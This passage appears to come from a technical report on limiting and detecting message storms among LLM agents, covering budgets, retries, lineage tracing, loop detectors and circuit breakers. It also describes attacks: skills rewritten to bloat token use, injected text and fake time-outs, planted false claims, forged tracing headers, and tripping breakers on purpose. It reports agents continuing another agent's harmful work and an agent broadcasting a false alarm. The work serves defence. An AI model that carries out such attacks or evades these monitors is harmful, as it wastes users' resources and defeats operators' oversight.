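An agent's reply is a new message, so the software around the agents has to copy the hop count from the message that prompted it. When an agent reads several messages and writes one answer, the software has to choose which count to copy. Only the highest count preserves the guarantee, because with the lowest, a steady supply of new messages can keep old material circulating forever. The drawback of using the highest is that an old message in the inbox can cut off a conversation that has just begun.

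The limit can also cut off useful conversations. With a limit of three hops, two agents can exchange a question, an answer and a follow-up question, but not the second answer. If a heartbeat or scheduled task starts a new chain every half hour, the count restarts each time.

### Divided budgets

A message budget directly limits the total number of deliveries. Suppose the task behind the example storm starts with a budget of 200 deliveries. An agent subtracts one for each delivery it causes and divides the remainder among the recipients.

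1. The first message costs 10 units and leaves 190, so each of the ten recipients gets 19.
2. Each recipient pays 10 units for its own message and passes on the remaining nine, one each to nine of the ten agents it writes to.
3. These 90 recipients can each write to one agent, which uses up the budget.

The total is 10 + 100 + 90 = 200 deliveries. It can't exceed 200, whatever the fan-out or response rate, because each delivery uses up a unit of the budget and dividing the budget doesn't create more units. Agents also can't reuse their shares, unlike proxies under Max-Breadth in internet telephony.

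| Limit | Deliveries in the example storm | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,111,110 after six generations | Traffic keeps growing |
| Token bucket for each agent (r = 2, b = 10) | About 123,000 in the first hour | 2,000 a minute indefinitely |
| Hop limit of 3 | 1,110 | Traffic ends |
| Divided budget of 200 | 200 | Traffic ends |

If a budget is divided among agents in advance, an agent with a hard subtask may run out while another has units it will never need. A shared pool of the same size avoids this, but one agent can empty it. Both limits apply per task, so at 200 deliveries each, 1,000 tasks could still cause 200,000 deliveries. A budget counted in tokens of text instead of deliveries would also cover messages that take a lot of computation to process.

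### What frameworks and protocols provide

LangGraph, the framework used in the guardrail experiments, stops a run with an error after a maximum number of steps. The limit is meant to prevent infinite loops, according to *GraphRecursionError*, a documentation page from LangGraph's maker, LangChain. Another LangChain page, *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT*, shows a typical cause, two nodes that each lead to the other. It also notes that complex graphs may reach the default limit without any fault, and shows how to raise it, for example to 100.

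This limit covers one run and counts steps, not messages. Several agents can work in parallel within one step, so 100 steps with ten agents could mean 1,000 model calls. CrewAI, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK also let developers cap the turns or iterations of an agent or a run. OpenClaw caps the turns in a direct exchange between two agents, but that cap presumably didn't apply to the hour-long relay between Ash and Flux, which ran through Discord.

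Ordinary workflow software has the same problem. Bubble is a platform for building web applications without writing code, and its workflows can schedule themselves or each other. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a hop limit meant to prevent large accidental spikes in computing work. The developer sets a maximum depth for the whole application, and Bubble terminates any workflow scheduled beyond it. The feature doesn't limit how many workflows each one can schedule, so if each schedules ten others, a single workflow could still cause 1,110 more runs under a maximum depth of three.

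When a network combines several frameworks, the limits within each one don't set a limit for the whole network. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh et al., 2025) describes rate limits as ad hoc and specific to each framework in systems where models call outside functions. A shared protocol could set a common rule, but the protocols in use seem to leave rate limits to the operator.

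*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three protocols: Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which IBM launched, and CORAL, which combines messaging with payments on a blockchain. ACP agents find each other through a central registry. ACP supports rate limits and can require some computation before each request, but both protections are optional, so an attacker could flood an unprotected registry with thousands of fake entries. Louck and colleagues drew this conclusion from earlier literature and did not test it.

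Louck and colleagues tested the official CORAL server. In each of 50 trials, their program opened 20 sessions and 20 simultaneous connections without meeting a rate limit. Each new session puts a heavy load on the server, which starts containers and reserves memory for it. They call the result full resource exhaustion, but they report no crash or slowdown, and their test would have missed a limit of, say, 50 sessions. Fees on CORAL's blockchain transactions limit mass payments by making them expensive, but they don't apply to ordinary messages.

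The comparison rates this type of attack as not applicable to A2A because the protocol has no central registry to flood. This rating doesn't measure the risk of storms. Two A2A agents can still delegate a task back and forth, and none of the 14 weaknesses in the comparison concerns loops between agents.

| Software or protocol | What it limits | What the limit covers | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
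| LangGraph | Steps | One run | On, and developers can raise it |
| Bubble | Depth of workflows that schedule workflows | Each chain, with one setting per application | The developer chooses the depth |
| ACP | Requests | The shared registry | Optional |
| CORAL server | New sessions | The whole server | No limit met at 20 sessions |

In gossip networks, agents pass news to a few peers at a time. Besides hop counts, *Revisiting Gossip Protocols* suggests that each agent forward at most N different new messages per unit of time and ignore messages that turn up too often. If each of n agents forwards to k others, a cap of N limits traffic to n × N × k deliveries per unit of time. But an attacker who sends N bogus updates first could use up the allowance for genuine ones, and agents might ignore a true alarm because it turns up as often as spam. The paper presents these ideas as a research agenda,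 not a tested design.

*A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* suggests that agents stop spreading an update once they estimate that most others have it. Agents would throttle routine news, such as battery levels, and pass on safety warnings aggressively. This would reduce traffic in normal operation, but anyone who can make a message look urgent could get around the limits. The false alarm that Ash sent to all its contacts would probably have qualified as a safety warning.

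### How retries keep a system overloaded

When a limit rejects a message, the sender often tries again. Suppose agents send eight new messages a minute to a guardrail that can check 12. If no result arrives within a minute, the software resends the message, up to three times. In normal operation, every result arrives within a minute, and the guardrail is busy two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the guardrail then fails for ten minutes. When it comes back, about 270 messages and copies are waiting, and clearing them would take more than 20 minutes. Every new message therefore waits longer than a minute, and the software sends all three extra copies of it. The guardrail now receives 32 messages a minute instead of eight. It works constantly, but mostly on copies whose senders have given up, and the queue keeps growing long after the original fault has ended.

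Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, call this a metastable failure: an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has disappeared. Such a system can run normally or stay overloaded at the same rate of new work. With four attempts per message and a guardrail that can handle 12 attempts a minute, this system would recover on its own only if the agents sent fewer than three new messages a minute. Otherwise, the operator has to cut the load sharply, or clear the queue and stop the retries.

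Back-off means waiting longer before each new attempt, for example one minute, then two, then four. Adding a random delay keeps agents from all resending at the same moment. Back-off helps with short faults because the service may recover before most of the repeat attempts arrive. In a long overload, it only postpones them. If agents keep sending eight new messages a minute and each still leads to four attempts, the load eventually returns to 32 attempts a minute.

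A retry budget limits the number of copies instead. Suppose the budget allows at most one retry for every ten new messages. The guardrail receives at most 8.8 messages a minute, even when every message times out. A ten-minute failure leaves 88 messages waiting, and the guardrail clears them in just under half an hour. If it also discards messages whose senders have stopped waiting, it recovers much sooner.

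Retries are harder to control among language-model agents than in ordinary software, because both the model and the software beneath it can retry. If the model makes a request and repeats it three times, and the software sends each of those four requests four times, the result is 16 attempts. An agent may also reword the request or ask a different agent for help, and a program that counts identical retries would miss both. Handling the error message also uses tokens, because the model rereads the conversation to decide what to do. The software could avoid this by holding a rejected message until the agent's next permit arrives, without calling the model.

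### When limits interrupt useful work

A limit low enough to stop an attack may also stop the task. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SKILLBLOAT*, measured this with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. They rewrote 50 skills so that the agents would do unnecessary checks, reports and retries while completing their tasks. For each task, they tried 20 rewritten versions and kept the one that used the most tokens. They then reran that version with the agent's output capped at twice the normal amount for the task.

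| Agent and model | Tokens used, no cap | Tokens used, with cap | Completed, original skill | Completed, attack without cap | Completed, attack with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3× | 1.36× | 76% | 80% | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4× | 1.24× | 90% | 92% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1× | 1.39× | 86% | 92% | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0× | 1.34× | 94% | 88% | 64% |

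The cap removed most of the extra cost, but with GLM-5 it also nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The agents often hit the cap before they had finished the real work.

A cap of twice the normal output can be very small. For one task, classifying a meditation log, Zheng and Chen's prices imply that only about 700 of the 38,410 tokens in a normal run were output. The cap would have been about 1,400 tokens, which a single unnecessary report could use up. Zheng and Chen did not run the original skills under the cap, so their test doesn't show how often the cap would interrupt tasks that nobody had attacked.

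In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to limit token use with less damage. Their system divides a task into fixed subtasks and sends every model or tool call through a central gateway.

1. Each subtask gets one token budget, which retrying or replanning can't renew. The system sets the amount from earlier normal runs, at roughly the level that covers 95 per cent of tasks, with a correction for unusually expensive ones and a margin of 2 per cent.
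2. Before each call to the model, the gateway reserves the highest possible cost, which is the input plus the maximum output. Afterwards it returns what the call did not use. The total can therefore never exceed the cap for the whole task.
3. The next subtask can begin only when the system has confirmed the result in the actual business records, such as an order database. An agent's claim that it has finished doesn't count.
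4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the system can restart it from the last confirmed state. All restarts share a pool of 10 per cent of the total cap, with at most three attempts per task. The system never refills the pool.

The reservation in the second step is cautious. A call with 6,000 tokens of input and a maximum output of 16,000 needs 22,000 tokens in the budget, even if the answer is only two sentences long.

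Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 customer-service and similar tasks, against an agent with the same subtasks but no budgets. They attacked both agents by adding text that stayed in the conversation, by padding a tool's result, or by faking time-out errors that told the agent to try again. These are the results with the model Qwen3.8-Flash, each attack at its strongest setting:

| Condition | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Tasks completed without budgets | Tasks completed with budgets |
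|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | 76% | 76% |
| Up to four added texts | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One padded tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | – | 3 points lower than without |
| Up to four false time-outs | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The budgets had almost no downside in normal operation and worked well against the padded result. The test with false errors is weak evidence about endless loops, because four errors increased the unprotected agent's token use by only about a fifth. The method also has a gap, because the correction formula needs at least 19 earlier tasks but the results include one group of tasks with only three.

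Restarts made the biggest difference to the agent's usefulness. Without them, the agent with budgets completed only 21 to 31 per cent of its tasks, averaged over all attack strengths. With them, it completed 55 to 64 per cent and used less than 40 per cent of the restart pool. The pool is a form of retry budget, and the result suggests a hard cap is much less disruptive if the system can return to confirmed work and discard the text that caused the problem.

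The test used one agent with tools and a list of subtasks known in advance. Agents that invent subtasks and hand them to each other would need a rule for dividing the budget while they work. The design also depends on business records that can confirm each step, and a research or writing task may not have such records.

### Using up an allowance to silence others

Limits give an attacker something new to exhaust. Suppose 100 agents share an allowance of 1,000 messages an hour. One compromised agent can use it up in the first minute, and the other 99 then can't send anything until the hour is over. This can happen even if R is zero throughout. Storm control on Ethernet switches has the same weakness.

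If 100 agents share a limit of 1,000 messages, one compromised agent could use them all. Giving each agent ten messages would prevent this, but a busy agent could not use what idle agents leave over. A middle option is to reserve five messages for each agent and let them share the other 500. The compromised agent could then send at most 505, and each of the others would still have five.

Shares only work if agents can't invent identities. In all 50 trials of one test, the CORAL server accepted a connection under a made-up agent name. On such a server, an attacker could claim a new share with every new name.

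An attacker can also make other agents use up their own allowances. One message that draws a reply from each of 99 agents uses one unit of the attacker's allowance and 99 units of the others'. A divided budget prevents this if the software counts each reply against the budget of the message that prompted it, because an attacker with ten units can then cause at most ten deliveries. The software would need to record each message's lineage, meaning the earlier messages that led to it.

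Lineage doesn't help when the attacker's text arrives inside someone else's task, for instance on a web page that an agent reads. The extra work then uses up the user's budget, and the task fails once the budget is empty. In the *Bounded Autonomy* test, the agent with budgets did about as well as the agent without them when up to three texts were added, and fell behind only with up to four. The system allowed three restarts, so it may have been unable to recover from a fourth text. An attacker who wants to stop the task, and doesn't care how much the task costs, could find an agent with a budget easier to attack.

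An operator's commands should not count against these limits. Otherwise, a storm that used up the allowance would also block an order to stop.

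## Detecting loops and stopping a storm

Rate limits and message budgets restrict useful messages as well as loops. Detectors are meant to identify loops so that software or an operator can stop them without interrupting other work. The simplest detectors compare messages or actions, while more complex ones record which message led to which or measure growth across a network.

### Recognising exact copies

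The software that delivers messages can give each one a unique number and remember which numbers an agent has already received. If a number turns up again, the software discards the copy before the model reads it. The record has to go back far enough, because if it holds only the most recent 1,000 numbers and 2,000 other messages arrive before a copy returns, the software will treat the copy as new.

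Rewording a message defeats this check, even if the number is a hash, which the software computes from the text. Identical texts have the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a different one.

Hashes can work better on an agent's actions, because a stuck agent often does exactly the same thing again. *TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, computes a hash of the agent's situation at each step. When a hash recurs, the steps in between form a possible loop. *TIDE* counts them as a loop only if they repeat the steps immediately before them, so going back to a page once doesn't count.

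*CURA* (2026), a study of alarms for agents that operate desktop software, examines a looser rule. It flags an agent if the same sequence of three actions occurs at least three times over more than 40 steps and at most eight of the last 20 actions are new. The rule agreed with human reviewers on 12 of 15 long runs, but 15 runs are too few to say much about its accuracy. It wrongly flagged repetitive work, such as formatting table cells one at a time, and missed agents that kept switching between wrong approaches.

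A simple step limit can also stop an agent that isn't stuck. Six of the failed runs in *CURA* reached the limit. In four of them the agent was stuck, three times because it kept reopening the same spreadsheet wizard, but in the other two it was still making progress.

### Lineage that agents can't rewrite

The software that runs the agents (the runtime) can trace a message's lineage regardless of its wording. It has a record of which messages an agent read before writing a new one, and can attach their numbers and history to whatever the agent sends. If a request goes from A to B to C and back to A, its lineage still includes A's original message, however often the agents reworded it. A single return to A doesn't prove there is a loop, because any worker that reports to its manager produces a return, so the runtime has to count returns and set a limit.

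Agents should not keep this record themselves. If each agent writes "hop 7, started by agent A" at the end of its message, a model may drop or miscopy the line when it summarises. An attacker can also include an instruction in a message to name an innocent agent as the source, or to write "hop 1" every time, which makes each message look like the start of a new chain.

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this problem. Its agents have no direct access to the message service. They hand each message to a program on their host, which checks, logs and forwards it. Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, the program treats all of them as used. This can link unrelated tasks, because an agent that reads 50 messages and writes one joins 50 chains. A declaration would narrow the record, but a compromised agent could presumably leave out the message that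 compromised it.

### Loop detection in AWS Lambda

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses lineage in Lambda, a service that runs a customer's program, called a function, whenever a certain event occurs. The event may be a new message in a queue. If the function writes its result to the same queue, it triggers itself again. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* explains how Lambda stops this:

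1. The event arrives with a tracing header, a label separate from its content.
2. When the function sends something to another AWS service, AWS's software library passes the header on. The header includes a count of how often the same original event has led to a run of the function.
3. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run and notifies the customer. Other triggers can still start the function.

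In an example from AWS, the header contains a code for the function followed by the number 5, which represents five runs. The function can rewrite all of the message's content without resetting this count.

The trace breaks if any step in the loop drops the header. Lambda can follow loops through its own functions, two messaging services, file storage and custom event channels, but not through the database DynamoDB. The function also has to use a recent enough version of the library. The Rust version, *aws-runtime 1.5.9*, reads the header from the function's environment and adds it to outgoing requests, so a request sent without the library would lack the header. An agent that replied through a shell command instead of its official message tool would break a trace in the same way. A malicious function could probably alter the header too, so tracing is a better safeguard against mistakes than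 against attacks.

Sixteen runs is a limit on depth. Because the count travels with the event, each branch appears to have its own count. A function that puts two messages back into its queue on every run could therefore run 65,535 times before all the branches reached the limit. The limit can also interrupt legitimate work, such as a function that fetches a long list one page at a time and queues a request to itself for the next page. Customers can turn off detection for such functions. AWS (2026) announced in August that it had extended the detection to all its commercial regions.

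### Similar meanings and false alarms

Where no lineage is available, software can compare what messages mean. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two lists a and b, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating an agent as stuck when consecutive actions score above 0.95. This can catch rewordings that a hash misses, but comparing only consecutive actions would overlook an agent that alternates between two different actions. The guide recommends combining a step limit with hashes and returning partial results to the user if the agent stays stuck. It also lists similarity and measures of progress as options, but gives no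 test results for any of these methods.

Legitimate work is often repetitive. An agent that reports every five minutes that a server is healthy sends nearly the same message each time. But agents in a loop can keep producing new content, as Ash and Flux did when they asked each other follow-up questions for an hour.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if loops are rare. Suppose agents have 100,000 conversations a day and one in 1,000 is a loop. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the loops and 2 per cent of the other conversations will catch 95 loops a day and raise about 2,000 false alarms.

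| | Loops | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 |

Only 4.5 per cent of the 2,093 alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 normal conversations. A second test, such as requiring the similar messages to share a lineage, could help. But it will remove few false alarms if the same repetitive work triggers both tests.

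Developers face the same difficulty when they look for loops in code before running it. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that maps how an agent program's model calls, retries and handovers lead to one another. It looks for cycles that keep making costly calls or adding to the conversation, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on one agent in the cycle, for instance, may not stop the cycle.

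The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 agent projects. Its analysis of the code alone produced 340 possible loops, 80 per cent of them false alarms. A language model's review reduced these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by inspecting the code. The confirmed loops came from 47 projects, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Unlimited retries were the most common type, with 17 cases, and 14 were conversations between agents without a limit on turns. The true number of projects at risk is probably higher, because the tool can't find loops that arise only from what agents write.

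### Estimating R from message counts

Growth across a network can reveal a storm even if every message is different. If lineage shows which deliveries caused which, R can be estimated as

R ≈ new deliveries / deliveries that could have caused them

If agents with fan-out k and response probability p decide independently, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the true value) after n deliveries that could have drawn a response is

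k × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The table uses k = 5 and p = 0.4, so R is 2, and starts with ten deliveries. It assumes that traffic grows exactly as expected and that the monitor combines all generations so far.

| Generation | New deliveries | Estimated R | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 3 | 80 | 2 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| 4 | 160 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

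After the first generation, the traffic could still be dying out. After the second, the whole range lies above 1, so an alarm could sound after 70 deliveries in total. If agents take 30 seconds to answer, the alarm would sound one minute after the start. The tenth generation, four minutes later, would bring more than 10,000 deliveries.

That is optimistic, because similar agents tend to respond alike. If they answered in groups of ten, all or none, the range would be about three times as wide, and the alarm would have to wait until the fifth generation, after 630 deliveries. Response rates from quiet periods may also be a poor guide. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) told agents to continue another agent's unfinished harmful work. The agents took harmful actions in 40 to 95 per cent of these cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal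 tasks. The experiment did not measure traffic or show a cascade, but it suggests that p can rise sharply once agents see others act.

Without lineage, a monitor can only divide the traffic in one interval by the traffic in the previous interval. New work distorts this ratio. If deliveries rise from 100 to 200 a minute, but 150 of the 200 are new requests from users, the ratio is 2 while R is only 0.5. The ratio also depends on the length of the interval. If R is 2 and each interval spans two generations, the ratio is 4.

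Ordinary delegation can also have an R above 1 for several generations, and normal traffic includes occasional very large bursts. An alarm that requires both sustained growth and high volume would produce fewer false alarms, but it would go off later. It would still miss a reply loop with an R of exactly 1, which never grows. Counting returns, as Lambda does, could catch that loop.

The monitor also has to cover all the traffic. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments for coding agents could reach each other over a default network connection. They sent three test messages across it. A monitor that counted only official messages would have missed them.

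### Tracing false claims

Several defences for multi-agent systems use lineage or message graphs to find harmful content. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a "genealogy-based governance layer" that checks messages between agents:

1. A model splits each message into single claims, and the software compares them with claims it has already confirmed.
2. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and blocks those that contradict them.
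3. The remaining claims are uncertain. Depending on the setting, the layer forwards them with a warning or checks some or all of them against outside evidence.
4. If a message contains a blocked claim, the layer returns it to the sender for rewriting. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops the claim if the contradiction remains.

Xie and colleagues also derive an early-warning criterion for when a false claim will spread. Let β be the probability that an agent adopts a claim from one neighbour in a round, and δ the probability that it later drops the claim. The matrix A contains a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue. The claim spreads from a small start if

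β × ρ(A) > δ

For ten agents that all read each other, ρ(A) is 9. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, βρ(A) is 0.45, which is greater than δ, so the claim spreads. If nine of the agents exchange messages only with the tenth, ρ(A) is 3 and βρ(A) falls to 0.15, so the claim dies out.

In a chain where messages travel only one way, ρ(A) is 0, so the criterion never predicts growth. An error can still pass from one end to the other, and errors did move step by step through the chains in the researchers' own tests. The researchers describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

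To test the layer itself, they planted one false claim per task in three agent frameworks, sometimes disguising it as company policy or an urgent security fix. For comparison, they asked agents to review their own output before sending it.

| Defence | Final results without the false claim | Seconds per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 101 | 13,212 |
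| Layer, fastest setting | 89% | 150 | 20,789 |
| Layer, balanced setting | 93% | 179 | 30,947 |
| Layer, strictest setting | 94% | 215 | 56,314 |

Despite the higher averages, the fastest setting protected only 20 per cent of the results in one combination of task and attack on LangGraph. In a separate test, detection alone was of little use. When the layer identified false claims but didn't block them, only 3 per cent of the results were free of the planted claim.

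These figures measure how far a claim spreads, not traffic. The layer would probably let two agents thank each other forever, since their messages contradict nothing. It also adds traffic when it returns messages. The limit on rewriting prevents a reply loop between the layer and an agent that keeps making the same mistake.

### Finding suspicious agents

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for compromised agents instead of false claims. After each round of conversation, it builds a graph with agents as points and their messages as links. A graph neural network, which combines information about each point with information about its neighbours, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags.

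The researchers trained the network on conversations among eight agents and used it on groups of 20 to 80 without retraining. After three rounds, 0 to 12 per cent of the agents gave wrong or malicious answers, compared with 23 to 51 per cent without the safeguard. But when attacks came through tools and the agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share was higher with the safeguard in all four arrangements tested. In a chain, for example, it was 29 per cent with the safeguard and 21 per cent without it.

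Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can act only after some agents are compromised. Later defences, including *SAIGuard*, use it as a baseline. The method was trained on examples of attackers spreading misinformation, so it is not a detector for storms, in which every agent may be honest and every message harmless.

### Circuit breakers

A detector needs a way to cut traffic, and a circuit breaker does this automatically. Its states are named after those of an electrical circuit, so "closed" means messages flow.

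- **Closed:** messages pass, and the breaker measures the traffic.
- **Open:** the traffic has exceeded a threshold, and the breaker blocks messages for a set time.
- **Half-open:** the breaker lets a few messages through as a test. If they cause little further traffic, it closes. Otherwise it opens again.

The test has to be large enough to detect a response rate that would restart the storm. Suppose each response goes to five agents, so traffic grows if more than one delivery in five draws a response. The breaker allows ten test deliveries and closes if no more than two draw a response. If the true rate is 40 per cent, the breaker will close 17 per cent of the time, and the storm can resume. With 50 test deliveries and a limit of ten responses, the chance of this mistake is 0.2 per cent. The test messages also need to reach as many agents as normal ones do, or the test will underestimate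 the fan-out.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for large economies of AI agents. Triggers would include a rapid increase in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The breakers would first impose higher transaction costs or rate limits on the fastest agents, and could eventually pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after a review of the cause. This is slower than resuming after an automatic test, but less likely to restart the same storm. The paper does not report a trial of the idea.

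### Isolating one agent or a group

How much of the network to isolate depends on which agents message each other. If workers write only to their manager, disconnecting the manager stops the messages but also stops most of the work. In a shared channel of 100 agents that each answer a message with probability 0.1, R, the average number of replies to each message, is 9.9. Removing one agent lowers it only to 9.8. Splitting the channel into ten groups of ten lowers it to 0.9, so traffic dies out.

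The *Airlock* experiments compare several kinds of isolation, although they too concern bad data and not traffic. In one test, a smart-home assistant read a faulty schedule and began to send wrong commands to a lamp. A separate automation agent, which never read the schedule, controlled two other devices. An alert identified the schedule 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. These are the averages over five runs:

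| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Answers affected by the bad data | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty output at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the source's links, as in *G-Safeguard* | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| *Airlock*, quarantine everything affected | 0 | 0 | 10 |
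| *Airlock*, remove only the assistant's access to the lamp | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source was almost useless because the assistant had already read the schedule. Tracing the data's lineage protected the lamp and left the automation running, but so did stopping the team. When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the source worked best, with no wrong commands and all 45 answers correct. Both versions of *Airlock* allowed only nine correct answers.

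Lineage did more to protect other workflows. Zhan and colleagues report that *Airlock* preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that also stopped every harmful action. But *Airlock* relies on an alert that correctly identifies the source and on agents not adapting to avoid it.

In a storm, an operator could use the same kind of trace to find all the messages that descend from the first one, then stop that family and leave the rest of the channel open.

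### Notices that need no answer

Isolation can cause new messages. If a breaker sends 100 agents a notice that it has blocked their messages and each agent asks why, the notices start another burst. The runtime should mark such notices so that no agent answers them automatically, as in the IRC and e-mail rules for automatic replies. It could save each notice for the agent's next turn rather than start a new turn to deliver it.

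Agents' messages are all automatic in a sense, so banning replies to automatic messages would end their collaboration. A no-reply marker has to distinguish acknowledgements, error reports and status notices from requests. The runtime should set the marker where possible, because an agent could forget it or put it on a question that needs an answer.

### Clearing queues and restarting

Stopping the agents leaves their unread messages in place. If they all restart with full inboxes, the storm can resume, much as the ARPANET's restarted machines received the old updates again from their neighbours. A safer restart would go as follows:

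1. Stop new work from entering and prevent agents from sending.
2. Copy the queues for later investigation.
3. Remove the messages that descend from the storm and keep unrelated requests.
4. Check the agents' memories, scheduled tasks and shared files for anything that could start it again.
5. Restart a small group, measure R, and then reconnect the others in stages.

Clearing queues is not enough by itself. In the smart-home test and seven other workflows, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented when the alert came. Agents had issued only one of them, and the other 75 would have come from work that had not yet run.

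Blocked messages may also come back. When Lambda refuses to run a function, a queue can keep retrying the message up to the queue's own limit, then send it to a "dead-letter" queue for failed messages. AWS warns customers not to let the dead-letter queue trigger the same function, since this would create another loop.

### Alerting a person

Some causes need a person's judgement, but an alert can arrive too late to stop a storm. Lambda's e-mails and dashboard notices can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive. Agents that take 30 seconds per answer could go through 420 generations in that time. AWS also offers a counter that rises as soon as Lambda blocks a run, and customers can set alarms for unusual activity or spending.

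An alert has to give the recipient enough information to act, which could include the first message, the agents involved, the estimate of R and the cost so far. It should be sent outside the agents' own channels, because a storm could delay it there. The recipient also needs the authority to stop the agents and a reason to use it. At OpenAI, staff learned of the message board a week before the server failed and advised that the run could continue.

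### Honest work and deliberate triggers

An automatic cut-off is worthwhile only if the loops it stops would have cost more than the false alarms it causes. In the similarity example, the detector raises 21 false alarms for every real loop. If a cut-off prevents all the damage, stopping every flagged conversation saves money only when a loop costs more than 21 times as much as an interruption. If an interruption costs 50 cents, a loop has to cost more than about $10.50. Slowing flagged conversations down instead, or saving their progress before stopping them, would reduce the cost of each false alarm.

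An attacker may trip a circuit breaker deliberately to interrupt the system. Suppose a breaker stops all 100 agents for five minutes when traffic exceeds 1,000 deliveries a minute. Eleven broadcasts in a minute, each delivered to the other 99 agents, would trip it, and eleven more every five minutes could keep the system down. Separate breakers for each sender would make this harder, unless the attacker can invent identities.

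More sophisticated detectors give attackers other openings. An attacker could send an honest agent a series of similar requests so that its answers look like a loop, or plant text that makes the agent look compromised. If a language model does the checking, crafted messages could also slow it down, as Zhou and colleagues showed with shared guardrails.

One compromise is to let breakers act automatically on a single lineage or a small group, but require a person's approval to stop the whole system. This would make it harder for an attacker to shut everything down, but a real storm that spread beyond one group would continue until someone answered the alert.
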